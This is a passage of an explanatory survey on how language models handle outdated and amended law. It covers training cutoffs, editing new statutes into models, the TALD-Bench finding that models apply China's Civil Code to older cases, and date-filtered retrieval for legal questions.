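Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs come from separate phases of training. But the scores of more than ten of the models they tested, from many companies, drop in February 2023. The questions or the material available online may have changed then, so the February 2023 drop is weaker evidence about any single model than the December 2024 drop.

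A model's cutoff can also differ between sources. *Dated Data* (2024) uses the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source ends. In its hypothetical example, someone seeks tax advice from a model that has a reported cutoff of 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. In the models it examined, effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the reported ones. Two causes were incomplete removal of duplicate documents and older text in newer collections of web pages.

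Both causes are likely to affect legislation. When a section that stood unchanged for ten years is repealed, copies of it, commentaries and advice pages remain online, while the new version may be only a few weeks old when training data collection ends. A model could therefore give the old rule even though the amendment took effect before the model's stated cutoff.

Models are often better at declining questions about unfamiliar news than questions about amended statutes. When Pęzik and colleagues told models to admit ignorance, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after its last detected drop, though the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%. ChatGPT-5.1 declined none of the questions about amended German statutes. This may be because the earlier law provides an answer that seems to fit, while there is usually no such answer for an unknown event.

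### Training new law into a model

A developer could try to update a model's parameters with each amendment. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 180 invented amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. Annotators from law schools wrote the new provisions, so they could not have been in any model's training data. For each provision, the annotators also wrote a multiple-choice question about a legal scenario in which the amendment changes the correct answer.

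One method was full fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's parameters further on a small set of examples. In these examples, the model had to recite the amended articles. The results show how often each model then recited the new text exactly and how often it chose the right answer to the scenarios.

| Model | Recites the new text after fine-tuning | Scenarios correct before | Scenarios correct after | Scenarios correct with the new text in the prompt |
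|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 77% | 42% | 44% | 64% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 93% | 42% | 40% | 49% |
| LegalAID-7B | 94% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| ChatLaw-13B | 1% | 27% | 0% | 45% |

Fine-tuning taught three of the four models the new wording but barely improved their ability to apply it, and it ruined the fourth. It also brought no clear improvement when Wang and colleagues showed the models an amended text and asked which article it came from. The models seem to have learned only to recite an article's text when given its number.

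Model editing is meant to change only the parameters that store a particular fact. One such method, ROME, left three of the four models unable to answer any scenario question correctly. Wang and colleagues also tested Self-Edit, in which a model writes questions and answers about the new text and then trains on them. Baichuan2 then recited every amended article perfectly, but its scenario score rose only to 47%. It also largely stopped following instructions, and when asked to name an article, it did so in only 2% of its answers. Both methods badly damaged the models' knowledge of provisions that had not changed.

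These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and they often failed even with the right text in the prompt. More recent work reports similar difficulties. The survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which edits to a concept's definition succeeded but had little effect on concrete examples. This resembles a model that can recite section 574b but can't decide the tenant's case. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) still calls large-scale editing a challenge. It proposes a method that generates some of the parameters anew for each question, and it reports clear improvements over earlier methods, especially in preserving unrelated knowledge. This leaves open whether the method would help a model apply an amended statute to a new case.

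Developers can also continue training on a much larger body of text, as the National Library of Norway did when it built Borealis 2 from Google's Gemma 4. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compared the two models on values that had taken effect before either model's stated cutoff. Both gave readable answers to 411 questions. Borealis 2 alone gave outdated answers to 10 of them, and Gemma 4 alone to 11. But both models answered few of the full 503 questions correctly, 14 for Borealis 2 and 23 for Gemma 4. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of any particular training text.

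Even a perfect edit would cause trouble if it replaced the old rule, because a tenant who objected by email in December 2024 still needs the version that required a signature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a legal model must choose between old and new statutes, but their benchmark tests only whether the model can tell them apart. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a 2025 method that leaves the main model unchanged and adds small trained modules as legal texts change. A separate component selects the modules that suit the period of the question. This keeps older knowledge available, but developers must still train the system on text that contains any new statute.

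## Why do language models apply newer law to older cases?

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced nine statutes, including the Contract Law, the Property Law and the Succession Law. Chinese courts still decide disputes about earlier events, so they must choose between the Code and the statutes it replaced. A language model biased toward newer law would tend to apply the Code even to a sale made in 2018.

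Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, TALD-Bench, to measure how often models apply newer law to older cases, and then looked for the cause. TALD stands for temporal applicable-law determination, the task of working out which version of the law governs a case. All nine models in their main test did well when the Code governed and badly when the older statutes did.

### When the Code governs earlier events

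Comparing the date of the events with 1 January 2021 is often not enough. The detailed rules are in the Supreme People's Court's *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2020), which is available in Chinese with a German translation. The general rule is that the law of the time governs facts from before 2021 and the Code governs later ones. If a fact began earlier and continued into 2021, the Code generally governs. There are exceptions and refinements:

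- If the old law had a rule on the point, the Code still applies where it would better protect the parties' lawful rights, social and economic order, and core socialist values.
- If the old law had no rule, a court may apply the Code's, unless this would clearly reduce a party's rights, add to its legal duties or upset its reasonable expectations.
- If the old law had only a general principle, it still governs, but a court may use the Code's more specific rule in its reasoning.

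The first exception is open to interpretation because the Chinese text lists its three conditions without an "and" or an "or". The German translator added an "or" in brackets. With "or", the Code would apply retroactively much more often than if a court had to find all three conditions.

Some subjects have their own rules about which law applies. Suppose a man died in 2019 without a will or any heirs under the Succession Law, and the daughter of his late brother claims the estate. Under the Succession Law, only the descendants of a child who died before the deceased could inherit in that child's place. The Code extends this right to the children of siblings, and it applies even though the man died before 2021, unless the administration of his estate had also ended by then.

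One contract can also fall under both laws. The old law governs a dispute over performance in 2020, and the Code governs one over performance in 2022. In an example from Conventus Law (2021), a tenant whose lease continues after the Code took effect can claim a priority right under the Code. A tenant whose lease ended in December 2020 has no such right.

### Scoring the choice of law

TALD-Bench contains 51,956 civil judgments that Chinese courts issued between 2022 and 2024. The courts cited the older statutes in half of them and the Code in the other half. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the articles that apply. The articles the court cited served as the correct answer.

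The score for a case is a fraction:

score = (provisions that the model and the court both selected, in the same version) / (provisions that the model, the court or both selected)

Suppose a lender sues over an unpaid loan from 2018, and the court cites the Contract Law and the Security Law. A model cites the Code's book on contracts, the Security Law and the Property Law. Between them, the court and the model selected rules on three subjects: contracts, security and property. They agree on the version only for security, so the score is 1/3. If the model had cited the Contract Law, it would have scored 2/3, because the unnecessary citation of the Property Law still counts against it. (The formula refers to individual provisions, but the benchmark's appendix assigns versions by statute, and this example does the same.)

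The researchers drew 100 random cases from each half and repeated this four times. The table gives the average scores with the models' reasoning modes switched on. For the last column, the prompt included a short reminder to think about timing.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
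| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |

Without the reminder, every model scored less than half as high on old-law cases as on new-law cases, which is too low to be explained by confusion between versions alone. A model that found the right provisions as often as it does in new-law cases, but chose the version at random, would average half its new-law score, or between 0.35 and 0.42, because the choice of version affects only the numerator of the score.

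The models also erred mostly in one direction, applying the Code where an older statute governed. Huang and colleagues weighted each error by the number of laws a case required, so missing one law out of three counts as a third of an error. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors were of this kind, and at most 14% were the opposite mistake. These figures slightly overstate the tendency to apply the Code, because an answer that cites both versions in an old-law case is counted as wrongly applying the Code, even if the model was only hedging.

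Newer models still have the problem, though some have less of it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.410 on old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323. Sol's setting with the best old-law score did 0.286 better on old-law cases than Sol without reasoning, but 0.106 worse on new-law cases. Part of the improvement therefore came from applying older law more often overall, but Sol also got better at identifying when older law applies.

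### Do models know both versions?

Models seem to know the old statutes, so ignorance of them probably doesn't explain why models apply the Code to older cases. Huang and colleagues gave models 50 questions, each showing the text of a provision and asking whether it comes from the Code or from an earlier statute. One shows the old rule on inheriting in a dead parent's place, which comes from the Succession Law. The models got 88% to 100% of the questions right, where guessing would get half.

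Another 16 questions tested the rules on the Code's temporal effect. One asks which law governs a dispute over later performance of a contract made before the Code. All the models scored above 80%.

On this evidence, the researchers think missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. But both tests are much easier than deciding a case. A question about temporal effect states the decisive condition outright, while a model reading a judgment has to find it among many other facts and dates. The 16 questions also leave out the special rules on subjects such as the niece's inheritance.

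Language models are better at checking whether a given version of a law was in force than at naming the version that was. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best model was right 61% of the time. When the models were given a version and asked only whether it was in force on that date, the best score was 93%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason first raised its score on this second task from 67% to 91% but didn't help it name the right version.

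The most common of those errors affected only the tag that identifies a provision's version. GPT-5.4 mostly left the tag out, while LegalOne-8B mostly invented one. Still, the results cast doubt on whether a model that can recognise an old provision can also find it unprompted.

Models also seem to recall the wording of older versions less well. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could recite articles from three Chinese statutes, on criminal law, criminal procedure and civil procedure, as they stood after amendments between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, and worse on earlier and later ones. A model trained more often on one version than another might well apply that version by default.

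This explanation is less certain for the Civil Code results. The Contract Law governed Chinese contracts for more than 20 years, so there must be a lot of text about it. Choosing between it and the Code also requires knowing only one well-known date, while a criminal case may require choosing among many amended versions of the same statute. Poor memory of old versions could therefore be a bigger problem in criminal law than in TALD-Bench.

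### What a reminder changes

A reminder to pay attention to when events occurred, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.13 to 0.50 at medium reasoning effort. The reminder had no legal content and didn't specify which version of the law to choose, so this improvement is the best evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation for the errors.

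Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less. Its scores rose from 0.01–0.03 to 0.10–0.13, depending on the setting. A longer prompt that explained non-retroactivity and its main exceptions raised its score only to 0.156 at maximum effort. Something else must be limiting its performance, but the study doesn't establish what.

More reasoning alone rarely helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's old-law score stayed between 0.131 and 0.146 at every effort level. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but Qwen3-30B fell from 0.292 to 0.020 with thinking mode on. The non-thinking version of this small model had the highest old-law score of any configuration in the main test.

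The reminder mostly helped models that reason before they answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.302 in its reasoning mode but only 0.015 in its ordinary chat mode. This fits the researchers' explanation that models can work out which version governs but by default apply the newer law without checking. More reasoning wouldn't help unless it included that check.

Huang and colleagues compared old-law scores with results on three general benchmarks, in science, academic subjects and programming, to see whether models that reason well do better at this task. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19 without the reminder and between 0.47 and 0.70 with it. These are rough estimates, because each comparison covers only 10 or 13 configurations, often two of the same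 model.

A more serious problem is that the researchers tested the reminder only on old-law cases. The word "retroactivity" may simply push a model towards older law, and a model that applied the old statutes to every case would also have improved on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that gains on old-law cases can come with losses on new-law cases. Testing the reminder on both halves of the benchmark would show how much of the gain comes from better judgment about which law applies.

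Some models may also have applied newer law because the ordinary prompt was ambiguous. Its question is which provisions should apply if someone encounters the case, with no date given, so a model could treat it as a question about today's law even though the facts are older. If so, the reminder works partly by clarifying the question.

### Measuring uncertainty

A reminder could help by making models reconsider a choice they would otherwise settle too early. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the probabilities behind the models' written reasoning. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every possible next token *v*. The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

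*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The entropy is about 0.69 when a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and about 0.20 when it gives one 95% and the other 5%. The researchers calculated the entropy at points where the reasoning mentioned the name of a law or an expression such as "entry into force", then averaged the results. They needed the full set of probabilities, so they ran four open-weight models on their own computers.

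Both versions of the reminder raised the average entropy and the score in all four models. With the longer one, Qwen3-30B's entropy rose from 0.315 to 0.462 and its score from 0.020 to 0.450. In Qwen3-235B, however, replacing the short reminder with the longer one raised entropy further but left the score practically unchanged.

The higher entropy is consistent with models weighing the old law against the new, but it doesn't show that they did. Entropy can also be high because a sentence could be phrased several ways, even if every phrasing applies the same statute. The reminder may also lead the model to discuss retroactivity at length, in which case the average entropy is calculated over different sentences, which may be harder to predict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't directly measure how many legal alternatives a model considers, and that they haven't shown that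 it causes the better scores.

### How far to trust the scores

TALD-Bench uses the court's citations as the answer, which is clearly better than assuming, as the Thai benchmark did, that the law in force on the day of the decision was the right one. The judge has already decided which version governs, taking the dates and exceptions into account. If the judge got it wrong, the benchmark's answer is wrong too. Two of the researchers, both with legal training, checked about 1% of the judgments, but only to see whether the software had extracted the text correctly.

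Some cases may not have a single right answer either. Courts can reasonably disagree about whether the Code protects the parties better or upsets their reasonable expectations. A court can also apply the old law while drawing on the Code in its reasoning. A model that relies on one of these exceptions loses points whenever the court didn't. This probably explains some of the errors, but it is unlikely to explain most of a gap as large as Claude Opus 4.6's, 0.820 against 0.014.

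The gap is also too large to be explained by chance. Four runs of 100 cases cover at most 400 of the 25,978 judgments in each half, but the halves differ by at least 0.46 for every model in the table, with standard errors of about 0.03 or less. Small differences between models are less reliable.

Absolute scores can also depend on how a model runs. With the short reminder and the same prompts and settings, Qwen3-235B scored 0.330 through an online service and 0.524 on the researchers' own machines. The two tests used different numbers of runs, but the difference is large enough that the exact size of the reminder's effect seems uncertain.

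The benchmark also doesn't show how often models choose the wrong law in practice. The researchers deliberately included equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, while the share of old-law cases in real courts should shrink in the years after 2021. All the cases come from one country and concern the same reform.

### Weaker evidence from Germany

In the German study, models' scores on older and more recent historical questions differed significantly only when the models searched the web. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for a bias toward newer law mixed.

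Huang and colleagues compared cases under superseded law with cases under current law, whereas the German comparison used two groups of questions that were both about superseded law. A model that always applied today's text could do equally badly on both groups, and the German comparison would then show no bias.

On historical questions about a single provision of German law, without tools, ChatGPT-5.2 got the version fully right in 35% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 15% and DeepSeek v3.2 in 12%. These scores don't show whether the models prefer newer law, because a general weakness in German law could also produce low scores.

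The names of the laws may matter as well. In the Chinese cases, the two versions are different statutes, and the model has to write out their full names. "Civil Code" is the right name for almost any new question about Chinese private law, so a model could learn to default to it. German amendments usually keep the name and number, as with section 81a, so a similar default wouldn't favour either version. If this is right, the bias in TALD-Bench is partly a preference for the best-known current statute, and it may be weaker where a legislature amends a section without renaming it.

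The bias in web search could have a separate cause. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages and asked language models to rank them by relevance. The models ranked passages with newer dates higher, although the content was the same. A search system that ranks pages this way could supply today's statute to a model that is not itself biased toward newer law.

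### When models prefer the older rule

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models were worse at identifying whether a later decision had overruled an earlier one in historical cases than in modern ones. Models may simply have less information about old cases, so this doesn't show that they replace old law with new.

Indian contract law provides an example of the opposite bias. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity AI on 60 cases. The systems did fairly well on long-established doctrine but much worse on questions affected by a 2018 amendment to the Specific Relief Act, where they tended to give the earlier law. The researchers suspect that decades of older judgments outweigh the newer statute, but they could not inspect the training data or the search rankings and don't claim to have established the cause.

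The Indian amendment was several years old when these systems were tested, so a training cutoff is an unlikely explanation. Models can therefore be biased towards either the older or the newer version of a law, even when their training data probably included both. The amount of text about each version may be part of the reason, but none of these studies measured it. A developer who corrected for newer-law bias everywhere could make the Indian errors worse.

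## How far does retrieval filtered by date correct the errors?

Retrieval filtered by date can counter a bias toward either older or newer versions of a law, because it removes all versions from other dates before the model reads them. Models using it can get almost every answer right when a question gives one date and asks for one number. It helps less when a question gives no date or several dates, and a filter that uses the wrong date can be worse than no filter.

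### From a question to a dated text

For the motorist stopped on 3 March 2017, the method works as follows:

1. Extract the reference date. A program finds the date of the stop in the question and stores it as *t*.
2. Filter the versions. The program keeps only those with *s* ≤ *t* < *e*. The version of section 81a without the traffic exception stays, because its validity interval ran until 24 August 2017. The version with the exception began on that day, so the program discards it. It treats every other section in the database the same way.
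3. Rank what remains. A search component orders the remaining sections by how well they match the question, ideally with section 81a near the top.
4. Pass the text of the best matches to the model, together with the question.

Step 2 leaves at most one version of each section, so the ranking only has to find the right section. But if step 1 produces the wrong date, the later steps can't correct it.

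Prior and colleagues extracted the date with a regular expression, a fixed pattern that matches text such as "3 March 2017". Other systems use a language model for this step.

### Why similarity can't choose the version

Without the filter, the ranking would also have to separate the versions, and common search methods have no good way to do this. Keyword search scores a text by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Suppose someone asks about the invented Street Markets Act, "How many days before the market did a trader have to apply for a licence in March 2012?" The 2010 and 2014 versions differ only in the numbers "30" and "14", and the question contains neither, so both versions get the same score. The date in the question doesn't help, because neither version mentions 2012.

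Semantic search compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the search ranks texts by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the text's vector *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The closer the question's vector and the provision's vector are in direction, the closer the score is to 1. De Martim notes that the vectors of successive versions of a provision lie close together because the versions share most of their words. The versions therefore get similar scores for any question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days" and whose two versions get nearly identical scores.

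Any small difference that remains may be unrelated to the date, and it can favour the wrong version. The question about the motorist mentions section 316 of the Criminal Code, on drunk driving. Only the newer version of section 81a refers to section 316, so a search could easily rank that version above the one that governs the case.

### Nearly perfect scores on French tax law

The highest scores for dated retrieval come from the benchmark FiscalQA Pro. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) built it from French tax law in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for retrieval.) They collected 32,436 versions of 8,076 articles from Légifrance, including 94 versions of one article on tax-exempt income.

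Article 219 of the tax code shows what the benchmark tests. It set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% for 2018, 31% for 2019, 28% for 2020 and 26.5% for 2021, and the rate has been 25% since 2022. A model without legal text answered 25% when asked about 2018, and so did a model given the current article. A model given the 2018 version answered correctly.

The scored questions avoid such well-known rates and ask for obscure figures, such as old thresholds and allowances. A program searched the version histories for numbers that had changed, the researchers wrote the questions, and a French tax professional reviewed them. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right article number and figure, which a program checks without using a language model.

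The researchers then kept only the candidate questions for which none of eleven models gave the right figure in four attempts each, without any legal text. They also dropped questions whose right figure still appeared in the current article, except for one that they kept as a check. This left 209 scored questions. An earlier abstract of *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* reports results for only four models and 35 questions, which were also chosen because leading models had failed them.

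| What the model received | Correct, 209 questions | Correct, earlier 35 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No legal text | 3.0% | about 7% |
| Current law | 2.7% | 11% |
| Five articles from a dated search | 98.3% | 83% |
| The right article in the right version | 99.1% | 87% |

The selection largely explains the low scores in the top two rows. Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't be expected to find a figure in a text that doesn't contain it. The 2.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often legal products that use current law make errors in practice.

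Even the weakest model in the larger test, Gemma 3 27B, got 95.2% right with the dated search, so the method doesn't depend on a particularly capable model. But the questions require little legal reasoning. Each is about one figure on one date, and 175 of the 209 name the article. In the German study, where models had to decide cases, only about half of the answers about recent amendments had fully correct reasoning, even with date-filtered retrieval. In the Thai study, a dated index recovered roughly half of the points that models had lost because of the wrong version of the law.

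The French search system separates finding an article from choosing its version. Its index contains up to three versions of each article: the earliest, one from the middle and the latest. The search picks five articles from this index, and a program then looks up the version of each that was valid on the date in the question. Matching an article through the wrong version does no harm, because the program replaces the text before the model sees it. The right version was among the five for 99% of the questions. The two exceptions were both questions on article 1417.

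Part of the improvement over the earlier test comes from a change in how articles are shortened. The researchers originally cut off each article after 6,000 characters. This removed the right figure from several long articles, so a system could choose the right version and still lose the figure. They now select the passages most relevant to the question, up to 8,000 characters, and have checked that the figure is always included. They also changed the index and added questions, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

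Other teams can rescore the published answers, but they can't rerun the dated search because the retriever is proprietary. The experiment also doesn't isolate the filter's effect, since it compares a database of current law with a database of dated law. A cleaner test would search the same database of all versions with and without the filter. Prior and colleagues made this comparison on some of their questions but don't report how much accuracy dropped.

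### Training a model to search by date

A database that records when each law applied helps little if a model searches it without specifying a date. Fan and colleagues found that existing models recited Chinese statutes best in their 2021 and 2022 versions. They trained a model, LegalSearch-R1, to include dates in its searches. It is small, with 7 billion parameters, and can search the web, open pages and search a collection of 16 major Chinese statutes in all their historical versions. Each article is labelled with the period when it was in force.

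When the model searches the statutes, a separate language model extracts dates, article numbers and keywords from its query. The filter keeps the provisions whose validity intervals overlap with the extracted period. Three methods then rank them: exact keyword matching, embeddings, and BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. The system combines the three ranks *r* into one score, a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

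score = 3 / (60 + *r*<sub>keyword</sub>) + 2 / (60 + *r*<sub>embedding</sub>) + 1 / (60 + *r*<sub>BM25</sub>)

Suppose provision A ranks first for keywords, third for embeddings and second for BM25. Its score is 3/61 + 2/63 + 1/62, or about 0.0971. Provision B ranks fourth for keywords and first in both other lists, so its score is 3/64 + 2/61 + 1/61, or about 0.0961. A scores higher because exact keywords have the most weight. Two versions of the same provision would typically have similar ranks and nearly equal scores, and the formula has no term for time, so the filter has to remove the wrong version before scoring.

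Fan and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model answers each training question eight times, and each answer gets a reward *R* of 0 or 1. Training then compares each attempt with the others:

*A* = (*R* − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers then get a value of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training makes the steps that led to the right answers more likely and the other steps less likely. An additional term increases this effect at points where the model's choice of what to write next was uncertain, which can include whether to put a year in a search query. The reward depends only on the answer and its format, so the model can learn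 to use dated searches only through their effect on the answers.

After training, LegalSearch-R1 made 502 dated queries on test questions of the kinds it had trained on and 537 on questions from other exams. Other search agents that started from the same base model made between 97 and 227. Fan and colleagues attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning. The number of dated queries rose from about 100 to over 250 during training, so training clearly mattered.

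The tools may also have led the model to add years to its queries, since the description of the statute search gives "2015 intentional homicide" as a sample query. The figures are counts of dated queries rather than shares of all queries, so an agent that searches more often can have a higher figure without being more careful about time.

### What the recitation score measures

One question in the recitation test asks for Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law as it stood in March 2004. The ROUGE-L score is based on the longest sequence of characters the answer shares with the official text, and identical texts score 100. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.73, and the next best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 63.30.

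Without search tools, DeepSeek had to recite the law from memory in this test, while LegalSearch-R1 could look it up and copy it, so most of the difference probably comes from access to the statutes. The fairest check would be the recitation score of a version of LegalSearch-R1 without its statute collection. Fan and colleagues trained such a version but published only its average reward at the end of training, which was 0.469, compared with 0.561 for the full system.

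Recitation is one of seven kinds of task that appear in equal numbers in the training data, and a recitation earns a reward only if it scores at least 95. If the whole difference of 0.092 came from recitation, access to the statutes would have raised the share of nearly perfect recitations by roughly 64 percentage points (0.092 × 7). If the statutes also helped with other tasks, the increase would be smaller.

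On the other six tasks, LegalSearch-R1 almost loses its lead, averaging 49.1 to DeepSeek's 48.4. That is still a good result for a small model whose base version averages 33.5. But these tasks include predicting prison terms and advising on employment disputes, and it is unclear how many of the answers depend on which version of the law applies.

One published example raises doubts about the filter. A couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarised will in 2002 and an audio-recorded will in 2004, the year they both died. Under the old Inheritance Law, a recorded will could not override a notarised one, but under the Civil Code the latest will prevails. LegalSearch-R1 included "2004" in its searches and correctly chose the notarised will.

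Fan and colleagues say that the filter returned the old law rather than the Code. Yet the search results in their transcript include both the old law and Article 1142 of the Code, which is marked as effective from 2021. Either the filter did not exclude Article 1142 or the transcript is inaccurate. On the published evidence, the model received both versions and chose between them itself.

### Questions with no date or several

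A date filter needs a date, and people often leave it out of their questions. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for staff at Chinese public-service counters. Questions to it often lack a year, a place or a category of applicant, because the person asking doesn't know that the answer depends on these details. If there isn't enough evidence, the system gives no answer and shows what is missing.

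The program that extracts dates for LegalSearch-R1 returns an empty list when it finds none, so the filter has no date to use. A developer could default to today's date, but this would be wrong for someone who asks about a blood sample taken in 2017 without mentioning the year.

Vague dates are also a problem, because the same program turns a bare year into a range from 1 January to 31 December. For "2017", both versions of section 81a would overlap with that range and pass the filter, so the choice between near-identical texts would again depend on the ranking.

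When a question contains several dates, the program has to find the one that determines which version of the law applies. Suppose a German tenant receives notice on 20 December 2024 and objects by email on 5 January 2025. If the date of the objection counts, as in the original case, the email is valid. A program that uses the first date in the question would retrieve the old version, which requires a signature.

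Some questions also require more than one version of a text, and a filter that keeps only one can't show what changed. *VersionRAG* (2025) distinguishes questions about the content of one version from questions about which versions exist and what changed between them. Its system handles each kind differently and, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, answered 90% of the questions on one benchmark correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. FiscalQA Pro doesn't test questions that require several versions, since each of its scored questions has a single date. Cymbler and colleagues also left out questions about an article "in its version prior to" a certain act, which would require a program to first look up when that act took effect.

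### Strict filters and wrong dates

A strict filter can do worse than no filter. In *TimelyRAG*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 12,000 Korean questions about laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service, with several similar versions of each rule. They measured search quality with nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents appear near the top of the first five results.

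| Search method (keyword search with BM25) | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No date information | 0.209 |
| Strict filter with rule-based dates | 0.168 |
| Date as part of the ranking (TimelyRAG) | 0.282 |
| Strict filter with the correct dates | 0.332 |

The strict filter gave the best result with the correct dates and the worst with dates from simple rules. A wrong date is especially harmful because the filter then removes the right document, which an ordinary search might still have listed third or fourth. Even with correct dates, the search often failed to rank the right document highly, so choosing the right version was not the only difficulty. The documents are synthetic, and real statutes may state their dates more clearly.

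TimelyRAG avoids removing documents and combines two scores:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × fit in time

The fit in time is best when the date of the events falls within a document's validity interval, and it declines with distance from the interval. A slightly wrong date therefore lowers the right document in the ranking but doesn't remove it. The weight α is larger when the question states a precise date.

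This tolerance is a problem for statutes. If the police stop a driver on 23 August 2017, the new version of section 81a takes effect only one day later. Because the gap is so small, the new version loses hardly any points, and similarity could decide the order again. The method is therefore weakest just before and after a change in the law, when people are particularly likely to need the exact date.

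Wang and colleagues chose strict filters because other signals can outweigh a low score for time but can't bring back a document that the filter has removed. To limit the damage from errors, their system excludes a document only if its confidence in the document's dates and scope is high enough. Otherwise it uses the dates and scope only for ranking. If too little evidence remains, the system loosens the filters one at a time in a fixed order. Loosening the date filter could let the wrong version of a law back in.

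Their system scored 97.7 on 200 questions, compared with 88.1 for a system built on Google's Gemini File Search. The researchers' company sells the higher-scoring system. The two systems also use different search components and language models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the filters. Strict filtering still seems the better choice for statutes when the date is certain, because a version that expired the day before the events is as inapplicable as one that expired ten years earlier.

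### Versions missing from the database

A filter can only select from stored versions. If the database contains only current law, a filter for March 2017 removes the current version of section 81a, and there is no earlier version to replace it. The ranking then returns other sections that were already in force, and the model may rely on one of them or answer from its training data.

Cymbler and colleagues expect their method to work in other countries, and they list Gesetze im Internet among the sites that offer versions of laws by date. But that site has only current law, so a developer in Germany would need another source, such as buzer.de.

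A complete history of a statute may still not contain the answer. Cymbler and colleagues excluded four questions about a ceiling per square metre in a French tax rule. The ceiling rises each year with an official index, and the tax administration publishes the new amount separately, so even the right version of the article doesn't contain the figure for a given year.

### Models that ignore the supplied text

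A model can also receive the right version of a law and still reproduce the version in its training data. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested for this by making small changes to sections of the United States Code, such as replacing "shall" with "may" or raising a number by one. Each prompt included the changed section and asked for the exact text of one subsection, so an answer with the original wording showed that the model had not used the text it was given.

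This happened rarely. In 1,000 prompts per model, GPT-4-turbo returned the original text 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's chat-bison 4 times. Models more often made other errors, such as quoting the wrong subsection, particularly when the prompt was long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% of these questions right when the material fitted into 4,000 tokens, but only 56% in the 32,000-token version of the test. A system that supplies a few relevant sections is therefore likely to do better than one that supplies a whole statute.

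Newer models seem to follow the supplied text reliably, at least for simple questions. The eleven models in the French test, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 99.1% of questions correctly when given the right version. However, the researchers had chosen obscure figures, so the models rarely had a strong memory of a different answer. Following an old text that contradicts a famous current rule would be harder.

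The German results are less reassuring. Although the filter admitted only versions from the right date, only 30% to 75% of answers applied the fully correct version of the law, depending on the model and the type of question. In some of the remaining answers, the model may have ignored the retrieved text, while in others the search may not have found the right section.

Models can also make the opposite error and trust an outdated text too much. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models a single outdated document on questions the models had already answered correctly. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones. The effect was also substantial in law and policy, and larger models were not systematically more resistant. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), explicitly stating when the old evidence stops applying helped larger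 models in the same experiments. A legal AI system could do this by giving the model each version's validity interval along with its text. But if the program has extracted the wrong reference date, the interval will appear to confirm that the wrong version applies.

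## What does the correct statute text leave undecided?

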